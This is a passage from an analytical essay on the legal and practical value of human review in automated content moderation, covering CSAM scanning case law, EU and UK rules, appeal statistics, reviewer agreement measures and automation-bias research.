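*Johnson*, which the D.C. Circuit decided three weeks after *Brillhart*, raised a harder problem because Google's video matching doesn't require an exact copy. If an hour-long home video includes one minute of known abuse footage, Google's reviewer has seen that minute, but a detective who opens the file may also see the other 59, and nobody can be virtually certain what those show.

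Because there was no proof that Johnson's files were exact copies, the D.C. Circuit would have had to apply the private search doctrine to an inexact match. It knew of no court that had done so, and it declined to be the first. Instead, it assumed that Detective Sullivan had needed a warrant and considered whether the evidence should be thrown out.

The answer depended on an unusual sequence of events that few future cases will repeat. After Sullivan had opened a few videos, a prosecutor told him to apply for a warrant to view them. He wrote an affidavit that left out everything he had seen. The magistrate judge agreed there was probable cause but refused to sign the warrant because he believed it was unnecessary. Sullivan then opened all the files. The appeals court held that he could rely on the judge's advice, even if the advice was wrong, and that it gave him authority independent of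 his first look.

A court may already have ruled on an inexact match. In January 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Gasper*, about a 16-second video on Snapchat. According to the court's opinion on FindLaw, no one at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed the video before an employee of the state's justice department opened it. Snapchat had used PhotoDNA, which finds near copies as well as exact ones. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that NCMEC had matched the video to "visually similar files" that its staff had viewed before.

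Similar files aren't necessarily identical. Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?* explains that the court still found that the police had virtual certainty about the contents, and held that a private search needs no human searcher. The same reasoning would be much harder to defend for the hour of home video than for a 16-second clip, which has little room for anything unexpected.

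### Could the Supreme Court settle it?

Michael Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case in April 2026. Wisconsin waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response anyway, which suggests some interest in the petition. The state then argued that the Wisconsin ruling wasn't final, that the case was a "poor vehicle" for resolving the split, and that the prosecution could go ahead without the disputed evidence, according to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026). As of 3 September, the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) listed the petition for the justices' conference of 28 September and showed no decision.

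The Court could also make the dispute about matching irrelevant. Judge Randolph, who agreed with the result in *Johnson*, would have held that Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the files, so it would not matter whether a person at Google had looked at them. Google had told him in its terms that it might analyse his content and remove child pornography, and federal law required the company to report what it found. Randolph compares the software to a dog that sniffs luggage for drugs.

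The Second Circuit rejected a similar government argument in *Maher*. Google wrote in its terms that it "may review" content, and in the next sentence it told users not to assume that it did.

The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* may strengthen the case for privacy. The Court held, six to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from Google, even though the user has shared them with the company. Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* notes that the reasoning could extend to other information that people store online. Randolph thinks the ruling doesn't cover this kind of case, because a phone generates location data in the background, whereas child pornography gets into a Google account only because the user decides to put it there.

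Users don't always choose to upload their files. Mark's phone, for example, backed up his photographs automatically. More basically, nobody knows for sure that a file contains child pornography until somebody opens it, and the users whom the software wrongly flags have accepted the same terms of service as those it flags correctly.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) ask the Supreme Court whether, after *Chatrie*, a user's agreement to such terms allows the government to search his files without a warrant. They are petitioning on behalf of Adam Blocker, who lost in the Seventh Circuit in May. If the Court said yes, whether a reviewer had looked at a file would no longer affect what the police may do, although review could still prevent mistaken reports.

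### What is one look worth?

For now, a careful police force will get a warrant before opening any file that nobody at the platform has viewed. A platform can spare the police that step by having a reviewer open the file first and noting this in its report.

Suppose 200,000 reports a year, about a tenth of those NCMEC traces to the US, contain files nobody has viewed. If each report needs a warrant that takes two hours of police and court time, the warrants would take 400,000 hours a year. Reviewers who spent a minute on each report would need about 3,300 hours. The true gap is smaller because one warrant can cover files from many reports, as Sullivan's application did with all nineteen about Johnson. But even if each warrant covered ten reports, review would take only about a twelfth as long as the warrants.

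Human review requires a person to look at the abuse, which can harm her. When the file is an exact copy of a well-checked image, her review adds very little accuracy and serves mainly to satisfy a legal rule. Her time is better spent on inexact matches and new images, where she might catch an error and where the police also have the most legal doubt.

Congress can't easily solve this by ordering companies to open every matched file. A private party that searches on the government's behalf can count as its agent, which makes the search subject to the Fourth Amendment. Under a Supreme Court ruling quoted by Police1, this depends on how much the government participates. If a law required reviewers to open the files, a defendant could argue that they were acting as government agents. US law avoids part of this problem by letting companies choose whether to search.

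It's also doubtful that review by NCMEC's staff could substitute for review by the platform's staff. NCMEC is formally a private non-profit, but Congress established it and a statute requires it to run the clearinghouse, so a court might well treat its staff as part of the government.

### "Junk" tips from Meta

In February 2026, investigators in New Mexico testified that Meta was sending them "junk" tips, and they inferred that AI had produced the tips. Investigators are well placed to judge whether a tip is useful, but they are less able to tell how Meta produced it, and a tip can be useless for other reasons.

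The main alternative explanation for the increase in weak tips is a change in the law. Companies already had to report CSAM. The REPORT Act, which Congress passed in 2024, also requires them to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone communicates with a child in order to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. In 2025 enticement reports rose by 158% to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes both increases partly to the Act. Federal law also allows fines for companies that knowingly fail to report, so they have good reason to report doubtful conversations. The police could therefore receive many more weak tips even if a person at Meta had written every one.

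Meta (2026) responded to criticism from NCMEC, though not directly to the testimony, in a May letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. Meta accepts that the surge in enticement reports made it harder for police to sort them, and says the REPORT Act was partly responsible. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC introduced a separate category for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was supposed to treat as informational. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was sending these reports straight to the task forces, and that fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%. If that is right, investigators had been getting many tips that neither organisation meant them to have.

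Meta caused other faults itself. It expanded its scanning of Instagram in mid-2025 and sent many duplicate and near-duplicate reports. Some reports contained gore unrelated to children because Meta's systems bundled files incorrectly. A person who opened one of those bundles would have noticed the error at once. Meta fixed the bundling and added more classifiers to detect gore.

The best evidence for the investigators' theory comes from Meta's age classifier, which predicts from a user's profile, activity and contacts whether someone who claims to be an adult is a minor. Meta used these predictions, which may often have been right, in its reports. Police said the reports didn't explain why Meta thought the person was a child, so they couldn't persuade a judge to authorise requests for records.

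Meta has since added users' profile descriptions and at least 30 messages of conversation to reports based on text. Since December 2025 it has also marked reports in which the software predicts that a user is a minor but no user says so in the conversation or a profile. These changes should help police decide which tips to pursue, though they don't make the predictions more accurate.

Meta also says that the age classifier had been in use for years, in which case it can't explain a sudden increase by itself. The new law and the wider scanning are more likely causes of the volume, while the classifier and the bundling fault explain why some tips were so poor. To find out how much human review would have helped, Meta could take a random sample of the tips that police rejected and check how many a person had read before Meta sent them.

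## Does a human reviewer make a decision accountable?

If people at Meta read every tip before it went to the police, the tips would probably be more accurate. Many people also expect human review to make a decision accountable, which is a separate matter. A Google reviewer looked at Mark's photographs, and he permanently lost his account even though the police had cleared him.

Accountability involves at least four things, and a decision can have some of them without the others:

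1. Someone can give the user reasons, meaning the rule and what in the post broke it.
2. Someone can reverse the decision while that still matters to the user.
3. Someone answers for a mistake, by putting it right or paying for it.
4. Outsiders can check the pattern, including how often such decisions are wrong.

| | Fully automated removal | Removal a contractor confirms in seconds | Reasoned appeal decision |
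|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A rule, plus a score or a hash match | A rule, plus the category she ticked | An explanation that answers the user's argument |
| Reversal | Only if someone complains or runs an audit | She can stop the removal, but can't reopen it later | Yes, though often late |
| Who answers | The company | The company, though the contractor may get the blame | The company or the appeal body |
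| Pattern | Easy to test, if the company allows it | Testable if the company records her time and disagreements | Visible only for decisions that users contest |

A classifier's score is a poor reason for a decision, because a score of 0.97 indicates how confident the model is but not what in the video led to the score. A hash match can provide a better reason if the company has kept a record of who judged the original file and why.

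Automation does surprisingly well on the fourth test. An engineer can run the same model on 10,000 labelled posts and calculate its error rate for each language. Measuring error rates for thousands of reviewers is much harder, because their judgements differ from one another and change over a long shift.

The contractor adds one real chance to stop a mistake, but little else. At ten seconds a post, she would review 2,880 posts in an eight-hour day. If a user complains a week later, she won't remember his post, and the company's only record of her reasoning may be the category she ticked.

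### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers all four tests, with exemptions for the smallest companies. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to tell the user which rule it applied, which facts it relied on and whether it used software to find the post or make the decision. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely" by automated means.

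The Act therefore allows software to remove a post by itself and requires human involvement only once a user complains. This saves reviewers a great deal of time but doesn't help the many users who never complain. The requirement that decisions be "not solely" automated could also be easy to meet. If software recommends rejecting a complaint and an employee agrees after five seconds, the decision isn't solely automated, though that would hardly count as supervision.

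A user who loses an appeal to the platform can take the dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. The platform must engage with the body in good faith and pay the body's fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. The user can also go to court. Regulators can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

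For the fourth test, Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and the number of complaints and reversals. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. This is useful for Bulgarian, but Arabic and Urdu aren't official EU languages, so the requirement doesn't cover the mistakes over "shaheed" or the Taliban news report.

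Under the EU's terrorist content regulation, Regulation 2021/784, a national authority can order a service to remove an item within an hour. The authority must give reasons, and both the service and the person who posted the item can challenge the order in court. Such a removal can be fairly accountable even if software carries it out and nobody at the platform judges the item, because an official has made the decision and has to defend it.

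If an authority finds that a service is exposed to terrorist content, the service must also take protective measures of its choice. Where these include technical tools, Article 5 requires safeguards to prevent wrongful removals, "in particular through human oversight and verification". It doesn't specify what share of removals a person must verify. A company could claim to comply by checking only a random sample, but that wouldn't help most of the people whose posts the software removes by mistake.

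### The scanning rules that lapsed and returned

*Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2021), the EU's temporary exception for scanning private messages, was more specific about when a person had to review material. It required providers that scanned to ensure human oversight and, where necessary, human intervention. They could not report newly discovered material or suspected grooming until a person had confirmed it.

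A provider could still report a copy of known material based on a hash match. Treating hash matches differently from the other tools' results was sensible because those tools make mistakes much more often.

The 2021 regulation expired on 3 April 2026. The European Commission had proposed a two-year extension in December 2025, but the European Parliament rejected it on 26 March, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a page in a Norwegian database of EU law. CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* reports that several technology companies had said they would keep taking voluntary action and scan messages when necessary. But the duty to have a person confirm new material was a condition of the permission to scan, so both lapsed. General data protection law still applied.

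In July, 314 members of the European Parliament voted to reject the renewed rules, 276 voted against rejection and 17 abstained, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*. The rejection failed because it needed an absolute majority of 361. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, completed the adoption on 23 July. The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 28 July.

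The EU's interim rules on voluntary detection run until 3 April 2028 and don't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

The new regulation probably keeps the rule on human confirmation. IBTimes UK lists human review among the safeguards that providers must follow. The introductory paragraphs of the regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), also refer to the reporting duty as Article 3(1)(g)(vii). That duty had the same number in the old regulation, in the same list as the confirmation rule, which suggests that lawmakers kept most of the list.

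The new text also calls for a complaints procedure, particularly for users whose innocent content a provider has removed or reported. Providers should publish the number of complaints, their outcomes and the false positives of each technology they use. Their first reports are due in early 2027, six months after the regulation takes effect.

These reports will probably be no better than the last ones. The old regulation also required error figures for each technology and came with a standard form, but the companies that reported for 2023 and 2024 provided neither the figures nor the form.

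Another safeguard, meant to protect privacy, could work against users. Providers must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it, and no later than 12 months after detecting suspected abuse, unless another law requires them to keep it. Mark didn't learn of the police investigation until ten months after he took the photographs. A European user who learned after 13 months might find that the company had already deleted the file that would clear him.

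### Britain's more flexible approach

In the UK, the Online Safety Act gives users a right to complain when a provider removes their content as illegal. A provider that follows Ofcom's more detailed codes counts as complying with the Act, but it may use other methods if it can justify them.

When an appeal succeeds, the codes recommend that the provider restore the post and, where possible, stop its software from removing the same content again. If the provider finds a pattern of errors, it should also change the guidance its moderators use.

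The codes are less definite about review before removal. The draft lets the provider decide what share of CSAM hash matches its moderators check, while the 2021 EU regulation allowed no exceptions to review for new images. A company can therefore concentrate on doubtful matches under the draft, but a user in Britain can't easily tell whether a person should have seen his file, and the provider's written reasons for its choice are more useful to Ofcom than to him.

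### What can overturn rates tell us?

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses. It should be low if the platform moderates accurately, but also if it rejects good appeals.

Suppose that users appeal 1,000 removals, of which 300 were wrong. A careful reviewer reverses 90% of the wrong removals and 5% of the correct ones. That is 305 reversals, an overturn rate of 30.5%. A careless reviewer agrees with the software almost every time and reverses only 30 removals, all of them wrong. His overturn rate is 3%, and a company could present it as proof that 97% of its contested decisions were right.

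Real overturn rates have the same ambiguity. Meta's overturn rate for child sexual abuse decisions in the EU in 2023 was 4.6%, based on figures in the European Commission's 2025 report. Facebook reversed about 13% of the removals of terrorist propaganda that users appealed in the first quarter of 2020. The difference could mean that propaganda is harder to judge, that people wrongly accused of sharing propaganda are more likely to appeal, or that Facebook's reviewers considered those appeals more carefully.

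TikTok's reinstatement figures don't give an overturn rate without the number of appeals. The rate would be about 33% if users contested 10% of the videos TikTok removed in the second quarter of 2026, and 17% if they contested 20%.

The EU's independent dispute bodies provide a better check on a platform's appeals because they don't work for the platform. But they see only the cases that users cared enough to bring, either after losing an internal complaint or without filing one. A body may also decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the post. Their overturn rates are therefore likely to be much higher than the platform's overall error rate. Default decisions should be counted separately, because the body makes them without seeing the post and they don't show whether the removal was wrong.

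A platform could measure the quality of its appeals more directly by asking outside experts to decide a random sample of its rejected appeals again, without telling them the original result. In the example above, the careless reviewer rejected 970 appeals, 270 of them wrongly, so a sample of 200 would contain about 56 mistakes. The careful reviewer rejected 695, 30 of them wrongly, so a sample of the same size would contain about nine.

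### The Oversight Board's first account ban

In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta didn't review either post promptly, so the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated the matter twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed a different post, which contained a sexual insult. It identified the threats and disabled the account only after the second escalation.

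The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent ban, upholds the ban but criticises how Meta decided on it. Someone in the journalist's position who didn't know anybody at Meta would have had no recourse.

The Board's main complaint about the reviewers' work is that their instructions give too little guidance. Most violations earn a strike, and Meta permanently disables an account that collects enough strikes within a year. But it can also do so after a single violation it considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation content. For these cases, reviewers consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board considers these factors so broad that two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same facts, and thinks the lack of guidance may explain why Meta missed the threats. It wants a more detailed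 framework that still leaves room for judgement, because reviewers who follow a rigid checklist can miss threats too.

Users have trouble finding the rules as well. According to one of Meta's pages, an account may be restricted from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, but another page puts the threshold at ten. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts and only blocks them from livestreaming. It had blocked the account in question ten times. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can livestream, and many of those never do, so some users would feel no penalty until they lost their whole account.

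More than 750 public comments met the Oversight Board's conditions. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them over child sexual exploitation content when they had posted no such content, much like the users who contacted the BBC. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The commenters chose to write in, and the Board calls the accounts of rapid rejections anecdotal. But it says an appeal isn't effective if a company runs the decision through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". It also says users should be able to explain themselves in writing and human reviewers should prioritize borderline cases.

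The ruling is limited evidence about Meta's bans in general. Users can't appeal account bans to the Board, so Meta chose the case, and it chose one with plain threats of violence. The Board heard from the journalist but not from the account holder. It hasn't yet ruled on a ban for child sexual exploitation that the user says is mistaken, the kind of ban that most upset the commenters.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles rather than formal recommendations. It wants companies to publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and how many they refer to the police, broken down by region and language. The list doesn't include the number of bans reversed on appeal, so outsiders could see how many people Meta bans for child exploitation but would learn little about how often those bans are mistaken.

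Formal recommendations wouldn't bind Meta either. Of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, Meta says it has committed to implementing 80% or exploring whether it can, which is much less than implementing them. The Board had earlier asked for the number of account restrictions and the reasons for them, by region and country. In a progress update, Meta marks the request as complete because its reports under the Digital Services Act now include such data for EU member states. In the same entry, Meta describes its commitment as "implementing in part", which is more accurate because those reports don't cover users banned in Brazil or India.

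### Is the reviewer there to take the blame?

Some critics think a nominal reviewer is worse than none. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and its makers, because she takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

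This could happen in moderation when a contractor who has ten seconds per post approves a wrongful removal. The company tells the user that a person reviewed his case, and it marks the mistake against the contractor. She didn't write the rule, choose the threshold or set her hourly quota. The managers who did are harder to identify, and the user may give up because he thinks someone has considered his side.

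Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* extends the objection to legal requirements for oversight. Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that requiring it anyway creates a false sense of security and makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software. He proposes that agencies first justify using the software at all, then produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. Green writes about governments, but a platform required to provide "human oversight and verification" of its removals could also comply with that wording through ineffective review.

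The best reply to the critics is that their objections apply to review done badly, and that a regulator can specify how to do it well. A reviewer needs enough time to examine the post, enough information to judge it, and the power to overrule the software without being penalized for slowing down. A contract or code of practice can require all three. An auditor can then compare the time reviewers take with the length of the videos, look at what their screens display, and check whether an account was restored after a reviewer cleared it.

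A regulator could detect rubber-stamping without reading any posts by comparing the share of the software's flags that are wrong (*e*), as measured in an independent sample, with the share that reviewers release of the flags they see (*q*). Even if every release is correct, reviewers have caught at most *q*/*e* of the mistakes. If 10% of flags are wrong and reviewers release 1%, they miss at least nine in ten of the wrongful flags.

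An auditor can also add posts with known answers to the queue, such as innocent news reports about terrorism. If a team clears 160 of 200 such posts, it catches about 80% of these mistaken flags, give or take about six percentage points. The posts have to resemble ordinary work, or reviewers will recognise the test and take more care than usual.

Large companies, at least, could probably give reviewers enough time for the most serious decisions. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent NCMEC more than 660,000 reports about inappropriate interactions with children. Spending five minutes on each would take 55,000 hours, or about 110 people working full time for the quarter. If half the conversations its software flagged were innocent and never became reports, Meta would need about 220 people. It had around 15,000 reviewers in 2021.

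This answers much of Elish's objection and is compatible with Green's, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. It doesn't help when the reviewer correctly applies a bad rule, such as Meta's old ban on "shaheed". The people who wrote the rule are responsible for such a removal, and an appeal can address their decision only if the appeal body may question the rule itself, as the Oversight Board did.

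## How often are human reviewers wrong?

The reviewer in the worked examples confirms 95% of real violations and clears 98% of innocent posts. Large platforms presumably know how accurate their own reviewers are, but they don't publish the data, as Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Outsiders have to estimate error rates from academic datasets, experiments and occasional unusual changes in a company's statistics.

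Even a platform can't simply look up whether a reviewer was right, because the correct answer is somebody's judgement too. One way to estimate her error rate is a blind second review, in which another person judges the same post without seeing her decision. Suppose that each of them errs on a share *e* of posts and that their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is

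*d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

If two reviewers disagree on 10% of posts and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong about 5.3% of the time. The true figure is higher if they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two Urdu-speaking reviewers both wrongly judged a news report about the Taliban to be a violation, which would have counted as agreement.

A platform can measure how often reviewers are wrong by giving them test posts for which experts have already agreed on the right answers. The results show separately how often reviewers remove posts that should stay up and how often they miss posts that should come down. But experts agree most readily about easy posts, so a test made up of these will make reviewers look more accurate than they are. A platform can also have a third, more experienced person decide the posts on which two reviewers disagree. This won't catch cases where both reviewers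 made the same mistake, because only disputed posts go to the third person.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a 2026 paper that tests AI models on posts from the social network Bluesky, uses blind labelling and a third opinion. Its two annotators agreed on every post in a subset chosen as safe, but disagreed on 163 posts in the subset of moderated posts. Most disagreements across the dataset concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. An error rate measured on random uploads is therefore a poor guide to how accurately reviewers judge flagged posts.

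### Agreement by chance

Two reviewers who agree on 90% of posts sound reliable. When violations are rare, though, they could agree almost as often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many posts as before but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

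Suppose Anna and Ben judge the same 1,000 posts.

| | Ben: violation | Ben: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: violation | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Anna: acceptable | 50 | 890 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 900 of the 1,000 posts, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.9. Each flags 6% of posts, so by chance they would both say "violation" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of posts and both say "acceptable" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is therefore 0.8872, and kappa is 0.0128 / 0.1128, or about 0.11. If each had flagged half the posts and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.8.

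According to *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa. The low kappa here reflects a real problem, though it may look like a defect in the formula. Ben would leave up 50 of the 60 posts that Anna would remove, and nearly all their agreement is on posts that neither would remove. However, kappa does make it hard to compare datasets with different base rates.

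In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets both when they looked for scams and when they looked for adult content. Yet the average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) across languages was 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently. It was 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral.

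Experienced moderators don't necessarily agree more. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which expert moderators on a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of the removed posts and had a kappa of 0.46.

### Slips, unclear rules and real differences

Reviewers may disagree for different reasons, and a low kappa doesn't distinguish between them. A reviewer may click the wrong button or overlook a caption. Two reviewers may read an ambiguous rule differently, or agree on what the rule means but differ over whether a particular post is a threat or a joke. More time helps prevent slips and clearer rules help with ambiguity, but someone with authority has to settle real differences of judgement.

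A platform can find slips by giving a reviewer the same post twice. Gordon and colleagues analysed 100,696 repeat judgements from a dataset of 1.8 million online comments, each rated toxic or not by four to ten crowd workers. The formula for two reviewers also works for one person's two answers, if *e* is the chance that she departs from her usual answer. In one band of contested comments, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which puts *e* at about 18%. Across the whole dataset, *e* averaged about 12%.

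Accidental errors at that rate can't explain most of the disagreement among raters. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 40% don't, removing the estimated errors still leaves a split of about two to one.

Engineers usually treat the majority label as the truth when they test a classifier. Gordon and colleagues instead compared the classifier's answer with each rater's own stable opinion. They tested a hypothetical perfect classifier, which always predicts the majority view, and a real one built on a popular design. The table includes ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

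| | Compared with the majority | Compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier: ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Perfect classifier: precision | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Perfect classifier: recall | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Real classifier: ROC AUC | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Real classifier: precision | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Real classifier: recall | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The perfect classifier's recall is so low because about half of the "toxic" judgements that people would stand by are about comments most raters found acceptable. The real classifier already matches it on ROC AUC and recall, so better software could improve little except precision. In image recognition, by contrast, a perfect classifier for everyday objects such as cats and cars would score 91% accuracy against individual opinions.

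Calabrese and colleagues take the view that a platform asks its reviewers to apply its rule, not to say what they personally find toxic, so a reviewer who departs from the rule is wrong even if she is sincere. I think this is the right view for quality control, provided that the rule settles the case.

Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Discussing actual cases may work better. The Bluesky annotators settled 21 of their 31 disagreements about random posts by discussing them, and refined their guidelines in the process.

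Some Reddit communities have a public record of disagreements between their volunteer moderators. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million decisions by people and bots in 24 mostly political communities. About 13.5% of the decisions were in cases where moderators contradicted each other. Trolling and organised raids on a community, which depend heavily on the user's intent, were more common in disputed cases, while spam was more common in undisputed ones.

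The 13.5% measures disputes rather than errors. It leaves out mistakes that no other moderator looked at, and the last decision in a dispute may itself be wrong. Moderators who reversed a decision had served, on average, 51 days longer than the person they reversed. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign of experts correcting novices, but the difference is small, and senior moderators may simply have the standing to overrule others.

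Contested posts may also never reach a human reviewer. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be most confident about posts that divide people, such as satire and reclaimed slurs. A platform that sends reviewers only posts with low-confidence classifications would miss many of those that most need human judgement.

### What reviewers let through

Reviewers also release real violations, and appeals won't bring these false negatives to light.

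*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares one randomly chosen rater with the majority of the others on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The single rater flagged 59.5% of the comments that the majority considered toxic and 6.5% of the rest. The rater agreed with the majority on about 91% of comments, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43. Roughly six in ten of the rater's flags contradicted the majority.

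If she replaced the reviewer in the earlier example and judged the 109,490 flagged posts with this accuracy, the system's recall would fall from 90% to 57% and its precision from 82% to 47%. Trained reviewers with written rules should do better than crowd workers, and the majority of a few raters can be wrong. Even so, the 95% and 98% in the example look too high.

Professional moderators also vary a great deal in accuracy. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judge posts for hate speech. When the moderators saw only the post, their agreement with the dataset's crowdsourced labels ranged from 73% to 92%. Some of the mismatches may be the crowd's mistakes, but those can hardly explain a gap of 19 percentage points between moderators.

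A platform can also act on an account but miss its most serious content, as Meta did at first with the bullseye posts about a journalist.

### When software suggests the answer

Reviewers who see the classifier's decision may be swayed by automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

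In the largest experiment here, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one let more wrong figures through than the other participants did. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66%.

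The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but just 31% of those they could catch only by understanding the rules. People sceptical of AI missed fewer errors, while offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants were checking emissions tables rather than moderating content, but recognising a news report that contains propaganda is more like applying a rule than spotting a swapped digit.

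Explanations can make a model's wrong suggestion more persuasive. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) reports that explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model, could lead people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. In *BiasX* (2023), expert-written explanations improved moderators' judgements, but model-written ones had mixed effects, partly because some presented veiled insults as harmless. Current models write better explanations, which help when the model is right but may make its mistakes more convincing.

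Software seems to mislead people less when it doesn't push a single answer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the German law that each post broke. Some saw one law suggested by an AI, with a reason, and others saw AI arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, the people who saw arguments on both sides chose more accurately. People who saw a single suggestion decided faster when it was right. The participants were acting as ordinary users, so trained reviewers might respond differently.

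Two other studies tested people on questions where a model was unsure, the kind that platforms tend to send to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers who saw only the evidence a model had gathered, without its verdict, improved from 71% to 79% accuracy where the model was right and did no worse where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right but did not rise significantly on the 76 questions it got wrong.

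Professionals may be less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did the kind of task they do at work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), about court rulings against people who fail to respond to a claim, found that reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice. AI suggestions can also offset people's own biases. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between customers and merchants. Advice presented as coming from an AI reduced most of their biases towards the stronger side, though it amplified a few.

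The Snapchat experiment is the closest to real moderation. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, a third of them with tags that marked, for example, which words named a target and which dehumanised it. The tags saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%. They did not significantly change accuracy, even on innocent posts and on violations with wrong tags. Showing moderators the relevant rule instead of tags saved no time, and most looked at the rule only when in doubt.

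That is encouraging, but people had prepared the tags, and 90% of the posts were violations. A moderator who always agreed with the software would have been right 90% of the time, but would be right only 9% of the time in the queue from the worked example, where 91% of flags are wrong.

### Thirteen moderators

Some professional moderators have stopped using AI suggestions. Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators in 2025 for an article published in The Star as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*. All but one said their AI tools made the work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and that she and her colleagues "don't even look at them". A TikTok moderator whom the article calls Kevin said the software might label a young child's face as a 17-year-old's, and that correcting it took time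 away from more urgent posts.

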